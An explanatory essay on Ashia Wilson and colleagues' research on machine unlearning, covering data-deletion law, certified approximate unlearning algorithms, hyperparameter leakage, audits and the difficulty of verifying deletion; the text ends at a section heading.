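# Ashia Wilson on machine unlearning and accountability for personal data

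## What a deletion request asks of a trained model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine learning model, or its outputs, so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Researchers began studying it largely because privacy laws let people demand that companies delete their personal data, and companies now train models on a great deal of such data. Ashia Wilson, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, has worked on unlearning since 2022, mostly with her MIT colleague Vinith Suriyakumar. She has a doctorate in statistics from Berkeley. According to MIT EECS's *Ashia Wilson named Junior Bose Award winner*, her research centers on optimization, algorithmic decision making, dynamical systems and fairness in large-scale machine learning. Optimization is relevant to unlearning because removing a person's data from a simple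 model means calculating how the best-fitting parameters would change without that person's records. The page *Ashia Wilson* of the MIT Jameel Clinic, a center for AI in health, lists a 2024 paper on faster unlearning.

### From the database to the parameters

A person who closes her account at a photo-storage service might ask the company to delete everything it holds about her. An engineer can find and remove her photographs from the company's files and her details from its database. But the company may also have trained a face-recognition model on its customers' pictures, including hers. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its errors on the training pictures are small. Each of her photographs changed those numbers slightly. No single parameter corresponds to her photographs alone, and deleting the files afterwards doesn't change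 any of the parameters.

This matters more because outsiders can sometimes learn about her from the model. In a membership inference attack, which Reza Shokri and colleagues described in 2017, an outsider queries a model and judges from its answers whether a particular record was in the training data. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions about examples they were trained on. An attack on the photo service's model would reveal only that she was once a customer, but if a model were trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, the same attack would reveal a diagnosis. Models that generate text or images can leak more directly, by reproducing pieces of their training data.

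Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, cite such attacks as a reason to doubt that erasing the record is enough. They add that a model's settings can also reveal some of people's data, though less obviously, because developers choose those settings by testing alternatives on that data.

Removing a person's data from a model can itself reveal that the model was trained on it. *Forget Me Not?*, by the legal scholars Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), describes attacks by Min Chen and colleagues that compare a model's predictions before and after an unlearning step. In some cases the comparison identified a person as a former member of the training data more confidently than an attack on the original model alone. A company that removes a person's data but leaves the older version of the model in circulation may therefore expose that person more than if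 it had done nothing.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, her request rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten". To use it, she needs one of the grounds the article lists, for instance that she has withdrawn her consent or that the company processed her data unlawfully. The company has one month to act, which Suriyakumar and Wilson give as 30 days. In California, section 1798.105 of the Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act, gives consumers a comparable right to have businesses delete personal information they have collected.

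Lawmakers wrote these provisions with databases in mind, as Hutson and colleagues observe, and the wording does not settle what must happen to a model. Hutson and colleagues read privacy law to mean that a company should eliminate the influence of a person's data along with the data itself. They cite Recital 66 of the GDPR, which mentions erasing "copies or replications" of personal data. The recital is weak support, because it concerns companies that have made someone's data public and must tell others who process it about the request. It is also disputed whether a model's parameters count as a replication of a photograph.

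In America, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further and ordered several companies to destroy models as well as data. They include Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app with face recognition much like the service imagined above, and Kurbo, a dieting app for children owned by Weight Watchers. Jevan Hutson, speaking on a podcast of the University of Washington School of Law, put the number of such orders since 2019 at "upwards of nine". Suriyakumar and Wilson treat the FTC's approach as consistent with their view that deletion should extend to models. The orders show that a regulator can treat a model as a product of the data used to train it. But the FTC imposed them as penalties for misconduct, so they do not establish that a customer can have a model altered on request when the company has broken no rule.

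In Europe, the answer depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, considered this at the Irish authority's request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board declined to give one answer for all models. It reasoned that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and may still be extractable. A model fine-tuned on someone's voice in order to mimic it can never count as anonymous. Authorities must assess other models case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract personal data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it, deliberately or by accident, by querying the model. The assessment has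 to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so a public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can reach. The Board also cautioned that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

If a model is anonymous in this sense and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the right to erasure under Article 17 does not apply to anything in the model. If the model is not anonymous, the company is still processing the personal data it used for training, and one can at least argue that Article 17 applies to the model's parameters.

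The EDPB, however, mentions unlearning in a more modest role. Companies often train on personal data without consent, relying on a "legitimate interest" that they must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. Extra safeguards can tip that balance in the company's favor. One of the Board's examples is a procedure for people to report that a model reproduces their data and explain how to trigger this, so that the company can try unlearning techniques. The Board distinguishes these safeguards from steps the law already requires, but allows that some of them may be obligatory in particular circumstances. It is firmer about unlawful training, for which an authority may order a company to erase part of a dataset or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

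Two later developments have refined the test for anonymity without answering the question about models. On 4 September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about an EU agency that shared data with an outside recipient. In July 2026 the Board (EDPB) drew on that ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, summarized in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). Under the draft, the same information can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do to identify someone. In its 2024 opinion, the Board told authorities to apply its most recent guidance on anonymity, so this approach will probably extend to models once the draft is final. A face-recognition model might then contain personal data when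 held by the photo service, which knows its customers, but not when held by a firm that licenses the model. The draft expressly does not address how to interpret provisions that require erasure.

The second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), deals with people who never had an account. Scraping is the automated collection of data from websites. The Board notes that it often happens without the knowledge of the people concerned, who then cannot ask for deletion. The draft confirms that the GDPR covers scraping of personal data for AI training. Its suggested safeguards include making it easier for people to exercise their rights and limiting how much a model memorizes. A legal commentary, National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), highlights the Board's acknowledgement that developers cannot currently make a model unlearn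 something easily.

The GDPR itself may change, as the European Commission has proposed amendments in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The privacy campaign group noyb reported in *AI* (2026) that the member states had backed a change which it says would create "massive loopholes for AI". Their backing does not make the proposal law, and in November 2026 the Swedish firm Lawgent still wrote of what the package "would change" in *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

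Settled law is narrower than papers on unlearning tend to suggest. A company must act on a valid request within a month and erase the personal data it holds. A European authority may find that a model contains personal data, and it may order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase it. But researchers infer from the evidence of leakage that every valid request obliges a company to alter its models. Suriyakumar and Wilson word this inference tentatively, writing that leakage "suggests" that deletion "should" require action on models. It is also unclear what kind of action would be enough. Hutson, on the University of Washington School of Law podcast, called it an open question whether regulators would accept approximate removal as compliance with the GDPR.

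### The retrained model as the standard

Researchers needed to define successful unlearning without waiting for lawyers to do it, and most chose a comparison with a retrained model. If the company deletes the woman's photographs and trains its model again from scratch on the remaining data, nothing in the new model can derive from her photographs, because they were not used to train it. Researchers judge every unlearning method by how closely its result matches this retrained model. In *Just Forget About It*, a set of slides for a talk, Suriyakumar (2025) calls retraining the "gold standard".

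A procedure achieves exact unlearning if its result is the same as that of retraining without the deleted data. Retraining trivially meets this definition, but other methods need less computation. In one, called SISA, developers split the training data into parts and train a separate sub-model on each. When a deletion request arrives, they retrain only the sub-model that used the person's record. However, they must plan for deletion before training begins and store many intermediate versions of the model. Suriyakumar and Wilson set exact methods aside because they require a lot of computation and memory.

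In approximate unlearning, the company adjusts the existing model, and the result only has to be statistically close to the retrained one. Training and unlearning often involve random choices, so each procedure can produce many different models, some more likely than others. The possible models and their probabilities must be so similar under both procedures that someone who examines the finished model can hardly tell whether the company retrained it or adjusted it. Two numbers, ε and δ, set how much difference is allowed.

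A company could fully meet this standard and still run a model that produces facts about the person who requested deletion. A retrained model is free of the influence of her deleted records, but the same facts may appear in someone else's records, or the model may be able to infer them from general patterns. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues describe "fundamental mismatches" in the use of unlearning for generative AI.

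A company could retrain a small model to handle a few deletion requests. It could even collect a month's requests and retrain once, since the GDPR allows that long. But it would have to pay for retraining every month for as long as the model is in service, and larger models cost more to retrain. Hutson gives the example of researchers who wanted to remove the Harry Potter books from a language model. Retraining from scratch would have taken about 184,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip developers use to train models, while an approximate method took about one hour. That model was small by the standards of 2026. In his slides, Suriyakumar calls retraining infeasible for the largest models and prohibitively expensive even for some smaller ones.

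### The case for deleting faster

Suriyakumar and Wilson ask "what does it mean to delete a user's data?" near the start of their 2022 paper, and at the end they ask it of the whole process by which a company builds a model. Their own contribution is partly an algorithm that handles deletion requests one at a time as they arrive. The law gives companies a month, but the paper mentions one setting that needs immediate removal, the UK Biobank, a large store of health data for research. Suriyakumar and Wilson also argue more broadly that delay can harm people. People sometimes ask for deletion because they fear what could happen if their data stays available, and they remain exposed until it is removed. If researchers can show that immediate deletion reduces accuracy only slightly and keeps its formal guarantee, companies have less excuse to use the full month, and lawmakers might be encouraged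 to shorten it.

The part about harm is persuasive, at least for data that an outsider could actually extract. The part about lawmakers is a hope, and the paper presents it as one. Four years later, European regulators are still working out when a model contains personal data, and they have had to concede that unlearning is hard. A fast response is also little help if the deletion is incomplete, because the company then gives the customer a false assurance. The paper proves that approximate methods, including its own, can fail once developers have used people's data to choose a model's settings.

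Her request can therefore fail in different ways, which three tests distinguish. These tests come from neither the statutes nor Wilson's papers. The first is whether the company has removed the influence of her data, compared with the model that retraining without her data would have produced. The second is whether anyone outside the company can check the removal, since she sees only a confirmation email and a regulator may see little more than the company's own documents. The third is whether the removal lasts, since developers routinely continue training a finished model on new data, which may undo the removal.

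## Approximate deletion with a mathematical guarantee

The numbers ε and δ, which limit how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one, have an exact definition. Suriyakumar and Wilson take it from Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*. Suppose a company trains a model on a dataset S of n records and then receives requests to delete a set U of at most m of them. An unlearning procedure takes the trained model, the records in U and some stored statistics about S, and outputs a new model. The model for comparison comes from training on S without U and then running the same procedure with nothing to delete. Training and unlearning together satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every S, every such U and every set W of possible models,

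Pr[unlearned model is in W] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in W] + δ,

and the inequality also holds with the two models swapped.

W can stand for any property an outsider might look for, such as recognizing one particular face with high confidence. Suppose the retrained model has this property with probability 10%. With ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, the unlearned model has it with probability at most about 11%. With ε = 1 the limit is 27%, and with ε = 5 it is above 99%, which barely constrains the model. The δ allows for rare outcomes that violate the bound on the ratio.

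The inequality comes from differential privacy, a training method that limits in advance how much any single record can affect the result. A differentially private model needs no update when someone asks for deletion, because nobody could tell whether it had used that person's record. But the training has to hide every record before anyone knows which ones must be deleted, which requires more noise and reduces accuracy. An unlearning procedure is given the records to remove and can use them.

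### One step instead of retraining

Suriyakumar and Wilson consider models whose d parameters minimize the average loss (a measure of error) over the training records, usually plus a penalty on large parameters. Each record's loss has a gradient, which gives its slope in every direction. At the minimum these slopes and the penalty's cancel out. Deleting a record upsets the balance, and the parameters have to move to restore it. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which a d × d matrix called the Hessian, H, describes. The update is

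new parameters = old parameters + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the deleted record's loss,

followed by random Gaussian noise.

Sekhari and colleagues had used nearly the same step, but with the curvature matrix of the remaining records only. When requests arrive one at a time, their method has to compute and invert a new matrix for each, and inversion takes on the order of d³ operations for a model with d parameters. Suriyakumar and Wilson keep the original matrix, as in the infinitesimal jackknife, a statistical technique from 1972. They invert it once, then multiply a matrix by a vector for each deletion, which takes on the order of d² operations. For a model with 784 parameters, one for each pixel of a small image, that is roughly 600,000 operations per deletion instead of 480 million.

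The simplest case is deleting a value from an average. The mean of 100 numbers is 0.5, and someone asks to delete a value of 1. The mean minimizes the loss ½(z − θ)², whose curvature is 1 and whose gradient at the deleted value is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The update gives 0.5 − 0.5/100 = 0.495, while retraining gives 49/99, or about 0.49495. The gap is about 0.00005, of order 1/n², whereas the deletion itself moves the mean by about 0.005, of order 1/n. The step used by Sekhari and colleagues would be exact here because it divides by 99 instead of 100. The gap grows quickly with the number of deletions. After deleting ten values of 1, the update gives 0.45 and retraining gives about 0.444, a gap about 110 times as large.

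The noise is there to hide this gap, since an observer could easily tell 0.495 from 0.49495. For a gap of this size, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula calls for noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00024, a twentieth of the change that the deletion makes. A company can't measure the gap without retraining, so the algorithm relies on a worst-case bound. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that the gap after m deletions is at most

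2m²CL/(n²μ²) + m²ML²/(n²μ³).

Here L limits the size of any record's gradient, C limits the curvature that one record contributes, and M limits how quickly curvature changes. The bound depends most heavily on μ, the loss's smallest curvature in any direction. Halving μ makes the second term eight times as large. If the loss is flat in some direction, adding a small penalty gives it some curvature, but a very small μ makes the bound, and hence the noise, very large.

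Some common penalties have a kink where the slope is undefined. One is the ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the parameters and drives many of them to exactly zero, so the model relies on few features. For these penalties, the algorithm takes its step on the loss alone and then applies a proximal operator, which finds the best compromise between staying near that point and keeping the penalty small. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the operator moves 0.35 to 0.25 and sets 0.06 to zero. Wilson, Maximilian Kasy and Lester Mackey had used the operator in 2020 to approximate cross-validation, which tests a model on data held out from training. The calculation is much the same because cross-validation also involves finding the model that would result without certain records.

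The guarantee covers only the model that the procedure outputs. To handle the next request, the company has to keep the original model, or gradients taken from it, and the old curvature matrix, which it computed partly from records it has since deleted. Sekhari and colleagues acknowledge this paradox in their title. Some stored information is often unavoidable. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows this for procedures that receive only the trained model and the records to forget. Different datasets can produce the same model yet need different answers after the same deletion. For instance, the medians of {0, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 6} are both 5, but deleting the 6 should give 2.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. For the woman who wants her photographs forgotten, the public model may be free of them while the company's internal files still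 hold information derived from them.

### What the experiments measured

Suriyakumar and Wilson tested the algorithm on logistic regression, a simple model that sorts cases into two classes, and averaged the results over three runs. In the first experiment, the model distinguished 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They deleted 5,000 images, about 40% of the data, one after another. The algorithm was on average 2,611 times faster than retraining and 2,045 times faster than the step that inverts a new matrix each time, with very little loss of accuracy. The result also held when they chose the deletions adaptively instead of at random.

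The second experiment used a model with an ℓ1 penalty to predict which patients needed more than 30 mg a week of warfarin, a drug against blood clots. The data covered 5,528 patients with 62 features each. Here the algorithm was 30 times faster than retraining but slightly less accurate.

The third experiment used a neural network, to which the theory does not directly apply. The network converted photographs of street numbers from the SVHN dataset into numerical features, which a logistic regression used to distinguish 3s from 8s. Because the researchers had trained the network with differential privacy, at ε = 0.1, only the regression needed an update. This update was 15,036 times faster than retraining, but only 17 times faster than the older step. The network's privacy protection also weakens as deletions add up. In general, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one record gives only ε = 10 for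 a hundred.

The experiments measured only running time and accuracy on test data. They show that the method is fast and preserves accuracy, but not that it removes data, and nobody ran a membership inference attack on the updated models. The MNIST and warfarin experiments also fixed the noise level at 0.01, whereas in the theory it depends on ε, δ and the square of the number of deletions. That square grows by a factor of 25 million between the first deletion and the 5,000th, so a fixed noise level can't correspond to the same ε and δ throughout. The formal guarantee rests on the proof alone, which assumes that the model's settings did not depend on the deleted data.

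### How many deletions a model can take

Each deletion adds to the error and requires more noise, until the model is no longer useful. Sekhari and colleagues define the deletion capacity as the largest number of records a procedure can remove while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable. For their method it is at least of order n/d^(1/4), leaving out factors for ε and δ, and the 2022 algorithm matches this. Differential privacy alone gives order n/d^(1/2). With d = 10,000 parameters, the first formula divides the number of records, n, by 10 and the second divides it by 100. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, study how tight such limits are for the privacy-based approach. All of these limits leave constants unspecified, so a company can't use them to calculate how many requests its own model could handle.

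No method can handle deletions beyond a fixed fraction of n, even with access to all the remaining data, because the people who leave may not be typical. If half the records are 1s and half are 0s, and only people with 1s ask for deletion, the average of the remaining records will be too low, however faithfully the company retrains.

Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) later reported a deletion capacity that does not shrink as the number of parameters grows, in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) found and corrected a mistake in that paper's accuracy analysis, in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*. The corrected error bound still does not grow with the number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors.

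Regehr and colleagues also worked out the smallest error that any unlearning procedure can achieve for losses of this kind. Up to a factor that depends on the shape of the loss, it is

1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The 1/n term is the usual error from learning from limited data, and the rest is the error added by deletion. Retraining has the same error without the exponential factor. For 784 parameters and ε = 1, that factor is 0.997, so even the best approximate method could be only slightly more accurate than retraining. At any ε that gives real protection, the advantage of approximate unlearning is that it saves computation.

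If ε is much larger than d, a procedure can do far better than retraining. The algorithm that Regehr and colleagues designed does so by returning, with high probability, a model very close to the original, which was trained on all the data. A company could therefore satisfy the definition with a large ε and leave its model almost unchanged. A claim of "certified" deletion means little without the value of ε.

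### A cheaper substitute for the curvature matrix

A network with a million parameters has a curvature matrix, or Hessian, with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert even once. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, replace it with an approximation to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to each parameter. This approximation needs only first derivatives of the model, not the second derivatives the Hessian requires. Lev and Wilson estimate the product of its inverse and the gradient by repeated multiplication on small batches of data, without forming the inverse. By their count, each multiplication takes about three evaluations of the model, instead of four with the Hessian.

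The Hessian equals the Fisher matrix plus a remainder that depends on the model's errors on its training data. In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, the proof of (ε, δ)-unlearning removes the remainder by assuming that the model has zero loss on every training example. This very strong assumption defeats the purpose of the guarantee. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove that when a model fits every example perfectly, the gradients of the loss vanish, and any deletion method based on them only adds noise to the original model. With a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, this is harmless because the retrained model would be the same as the original. But in a large network, many different models fit the data perfectly, and the original can still carry traces of the deleted records.

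Lev and Wilson later recast the paper as a study of influence estimation, which predicts how a model would change if some training records were given less weight or removed. Unlearning became one application among several. The revised theorem drops the assumption of zero loss and adds a term to the error bound that is proportional to the model's total training error, divided by n rather than n². Deleting one record changes the model by an amount of order 1/n, so unless the training error is close to zero, the noise has to be about as large as that change. A company could then get a similar guarantee by skipping the update and adding noise of that size.

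The method estimates influence better in practice than its theory suggests. In one experiment, Lev and Wilson looked for training records that made small neural networks less fair by sex or race, and unlearned them. The Fisher version improved fairness about as much as the Hessian version and took less time. In another, they approximated cross-validation for a network with a hidden layer of 30,000 units. The Hessian estimates were unstable and wrong, while the Fisher estimates followed the true test loss and took about half as long to compute. The first version of the paper also included an unlearning method for deeper networks, which was tested on image classifiers but had no formal proof.

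### Beyond strongly convex losses

The guarantees in both Wilson papers apply to strongly convex losses. Logistic regression with a squared penalty meets this condition, but neural networks generally do not. A neural network's loss can have many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting point. The Hessian of the loss may also have no inverse.

Later certified methods have partly overcome this limit. In *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) follow the course of training instead of analyzing its end point. They estimate how each record altered every later step and store the total as one vector per record. Deleting a record then takes a single vector addition, which runs in milliseconds, and they state that the guarantee also covers non-convex losses. However, the vectors require a lot of storage. For a model with a million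 parameters and 60,000 training records, they contain 60 billion numbers, which together record every person's influence on the model.

When many models fit the remaining data perfectly, Block and colleagues instead define the correct result as the simplest of them. They search for it by changing the parameters only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave predictions on the remaining data unchanged. They prove that this can recover the correct result exactly for linear models and for networks without nonlinear units. For networks with one layer of nonlinear units, they prove only that the model they obtain fits the remaining data with a limited number of units. In a text dated September 2026, Regehr and colleagues still list extending their theory to non-convex losses as future work.

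## Data traces left by model selection, and how deletion can be checked

Suriyakumar and Wilson's guarantee assumes that the deleted data had no effect on the model's settings, but often it did. Many developers use cross-validation to choose settings such as how heavily to penalize large parameters, and keep the setting with the smallest average error on the held-out records. A customer's photographs therefore affect the choice of setting as well as the parameters. The approximate update corrects the parameters but keeps the old setting.

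### A setting that depends on one person

Suriyakumar and Wilson show how this can break the guarantee with a constructed dataset of n − 1 records with the value −1/n and one record with the value n. The model is a single number that estimates the average. Cross-validation chooses between no penalty, which gives the plain average, and an infinite penalty, which forces the estimate to 0. The extreme value makes the average a poor prediction for everyone else, so cross-validation chooses the infinite penalty. Then the person with the extreme value asks for deletion. The remaining records are all equal, so a company that retrained from scratch would choose the plain average and get −1/n. The approximate update keeps the infinite penalty and stays at 0. The gap is 1/n, while the noise that should hide it shrinks like 1/n².

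This example is weak because the noise also depends on L, the limit on the size of any record's gradient, and a record with the value n has a gradient of about n. With L that large, the error bound is about 2/n, and noise based on it would hide the gap. But the same failure can occur when every value is small. Suppose, for example, that 57 people have the value +1 and 43 have the value −1, and cross-validation predicts each person's value from the other 99.

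| Data | Average | Squared error using the average | Squared error using 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 0.140 | 1.0003 | 1 | 0 |
| After deleting one −1 | 0.152 | 0.9971 | 1 | the average |

A company that repeats the whole process after the deletion gets 0.152, while the approximate update stays at 0. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.002, so the gap is almost 80 times the standard deviation. Someone who knew the other 99 values could infer from a result near 0 that a hundredth person had taken part with a value of −1, because cross-validation would have chosen the average if that person had been absent or had a value of +1. Retraining with the old setting doesn't help, because an infinite penalty gives 0 for any data.

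The two settings in this illustration are almost tied, and most deletions from a real dataset would not change which setting is chosen. But when a deletion does change the choice, a larger dataset doesn't make that change harmless. Near a tie, the jump in this example is about √(2/n), which is still 0.014 with roughly 10,000 people, while the noise has shrunk to about 0.0000002.

The abstract of the 2022 paper extends the result to all approximate unlearning algorithms known at the time, but the proof covers only those that take a single curvature-based step, including the paper's own. The same reasoning, however, applies to any method that leaves the setting fixed.

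How much a setting reveals in practice is less clear. A setting is often a single number, which can't carry much information about any one person. Papernot and Steinke (2021), whose *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* is the basis for the 2022 result, call settings a "narrow channel". In an example they constructed, adding eight outliers to 40 training points changed the best penalty enough to reveal the outliers' presence. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the leakage is modest if every training run in the search is differentially private. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, tested such private searches and measured far less leakage than the theory allows. Neither result applies to companies that tune their models without differential privacy.

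That company could repeat cross-validation after every deletion, but this would require much of the computation that unlearning avoids. Suriyakumar and Wilson do not develop an unlearning method for tuned models, but they believe fast approximations to cross-validation, which use nearly the same formula as their update, could lead to one.

### Traces elsewhere in the company

Developers also use people's data before training begins, when they look for patterns, drop features that seem useless or decide which records to include. Suriyakumar and Wilson think it "likely" that every unlearning algorithm, including exact ones, leaves information about deleted people in stages such as exploratory analysis and feature selection, but they prove nothing about these stages.

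A later paper, *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026), supports a related concern about data selection. It studied developers who use a private dataset only to pick useful public data, and then train only on the public data. In one common method, each public image gets a score equal to its similarity to the closest private image. An attacker who sees the scores can often work out which private image produced them. Wahdany and colleagues could also infer who was in the private dataset from the list of selected images alone. They could do the same by querying the final model, but only after planting specially made images in the public pool. A method that averages over all the private records leaked less, but was still vulnerable when the private dataset was small. Retraining on the same selection would not remove such traces. Exploratory analysis is harder to study, because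 developers may not write down their conclusions, and it is hard to say what they would have concluded without one person's record.

The gradients and curvature matrix that the 2022 algorithm stores are traces too. For logistic regression on images, each gradient is the image with every pixel multiplied by the same number, so a company that must erase a photograph should probably erase its gradient as well. It can do so as soon as it has used the gradient for the update. The matrix is harder to deal with because it combines everyone's contributions, though an outsider is unlikely to be able to extract one person's data from it without knowing almost everyone else's records.

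(ε, δ)-unlearning does not cover such stored information, but some other definitions do. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, describe one called deletion-as-control. It requires the company's internal state after a deletion to look much as it would if the person had never contributed data. Perfect retraining satisfies this definition, but a company that kept the old matrix would not. For logistic regression, the company can fix this with a standard formula that subtracts one person's share from the inverted matrix in only about d² operations.

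### What ε means to an observer

Suriyakumar and Wilson write that the practical meaning of different levels of ε is unclear, and they call for audits to clarify it. One way to interpret ε is as a limit on how well an observer can guess whether a company retrained its model or updated it. Suppose a coin toss decides between the two, and an observer who knows all the data examines the result. If δ is 0, the observer can guess correctly at most 52% of the time when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 5.

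These percentages don't measure how much harm a correct guess would do, which depends on whether the model came from a photo service or an HIV clinic. A small ε also doesn't protect the remaining customers. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, someone who controls a few records and deletes them one by one can reconstruct almost all the remaining data, even if the company retrains perfectly each time.

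An audit carries out the guessing game. *Machine Unlearning*, a set of slides by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, describes an auditor who receives a model, guesses whether it was unlearned or retrained, and repeats this about 1,000 times. If the auditor recognizes 90% of the unlearned models and wrongly flags 10% of the retrained ones, the ratio of the two rates is 9, so ε must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2, less a margin for chance. Poor guesses do not establish that ε is small, because a better auditor might guess well.

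An observer can also recognize an unlearned model if its error on the deleted data is higher than retraining would produce. Georgiev, Park and colleagues explain in an online introduction to their research that many unlearning methods raise the error this much.

An audit of this kind requires far more access than a customer has, because the auditor needs to run the company's training and unlearning procedures many times on datasets they choose. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, also assume that the auditor knows the model's starting parameters and the order in which training uses the data. They needed 60 rounds of training and unlearning to audit a method without a formal guarantee. An older type of audit they used for comparison could prove nothing from ten rounds, even if every guess was correct.

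Tests that take less computation may be enough to compare methods. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) analyzed a competition with nearly 1,200 teams and found that the ranking of the leading methods stayed the same under several versions of the test. But we can't tell from a ranking whether the best method is good enough for a deletion request.

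### What the audits found

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested several methods on a small network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. They set aside 4,500 training images. In each round they trained the network with a random half of these images, unlearned that half, and guessed from the final model which images it had used. For two methods whose guarantees cover neural networks, the audit gave very small lower bounds on ε. Training further on the remaining images gave a bound above 80, so the deleted images were easy to detect. The highest bound, 142.5, came from a method that uses the Hessian and whose guarantee requires a convex loss, which the network does not have. A company that applied this method to such a network and advertised its guarantee would, perhaps unknowingly, mislead its customers.

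The low bounds are weaker evidence than the high ones. For one of the certified methods, the bound stayed near 0 even at settings where the proof guarantees only ε = 100,000, which is no protection. Either the method removes data much better than its proof shows, or the auditor was too weak to detect what remained. Results also vary with the data. A method that deliberately increases the model's error on the deleted records had a lower bound of 79.5 on the photographs but 0.17 on text from Shakespeare's plays.

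Logistic regression, the main model in the 2022 experiments, is especially hard to audit. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited the method of Sekhari and colleagues on it and obtained a lower bound of 0. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) gives a likely reason. Membership inference attacks work best on large models that memorize their data, and they lose power when the loss is strongly convex, because every method then ends up near the same optimum. An audit may therefore add little for the models with the strongest proofs.

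An average result can also hide the people most at risk. In one test in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), an attack was right 54.75% of the time, barely better than chance. But when the attacker flagged only the clearest cases, wrongly flagging 1% of the unused records, the attack still caught 7% of its targets. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports that attacks fitted to each record were far more successful than a general attack, and that unlearning made some records easier to identify. Regulators should therefore ask for results on the most exposed people as well as the average.

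### Why a finished model cannot prove deletion

All of these audits test a procedure by running it repeatedly, but a customer wants to know whether the company removed her photographs from the specific model it is using now. The model's parameters can't show this, because different datasets can produce the same model.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, make this argument for neural networks. A network usually learns in small steps, each based on the average gradient of a batch of records. Different batches can produce almost the same step, so even a detailed training log doesn't prove that a model was trained without a particular record. A dishonest company could edit its original log, replacing every batch that contained the woman's photographs with one that has nearly the same effect. It could then present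 the unchanged model as retrained, and a regulator who recomputed each step would find nothing wrong. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a network for handwritten digits and found suitable replacements by random search. With batches of 1,000 images, the parameters after a replaced step differed from the originals by about 0.000001.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove deletion only by showing that it ran a suitable procedure. They propose verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a company performed the calculation it describes. Certified methods need this check too, since a proof about an algorithm is no help if the company ran something else. Thudi and colleagues concede that verifiable computation is not enough by itself. A company could use the deleted data to find replacement batches and then perform a verifiable calculation on those, so someone would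 also have to check where the data came from. They suggest that a trusted regulator could pay for these checks, which would probably cost too much for ordinary users.

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) argue that such fraud is easier to catch. They prove that, for several kinds of model, records that closely imitate the gradient of a deleted record are extremely rare. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which a regulator could detect with statistical tests. This makes forgery riskier, but the regulator must still decide how large a mismatch to tolerate. It must also see the company's training data and log, because it has nothing to test if it has only the model's parameters.

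Researchers have begun to build the tools that Thudi and colleagues called for. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. The system includes defenses against two known ways of forging batches, though others may exist.

The woman herself could try to test for deletion by adding a hidden mark to her photographs before she uploads them, then checking after the deletion whether the model still reacts to it. But few people plan for deletion when they open an account, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest company can defeat such schemes. According to *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (November 2026), no verification method is yet both accurate and widely applicable. A model can even pass several tests of its answers while the internal computation that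 produced the original knowledge remains intact.

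## Removal undone by later training, and suppression of outputs

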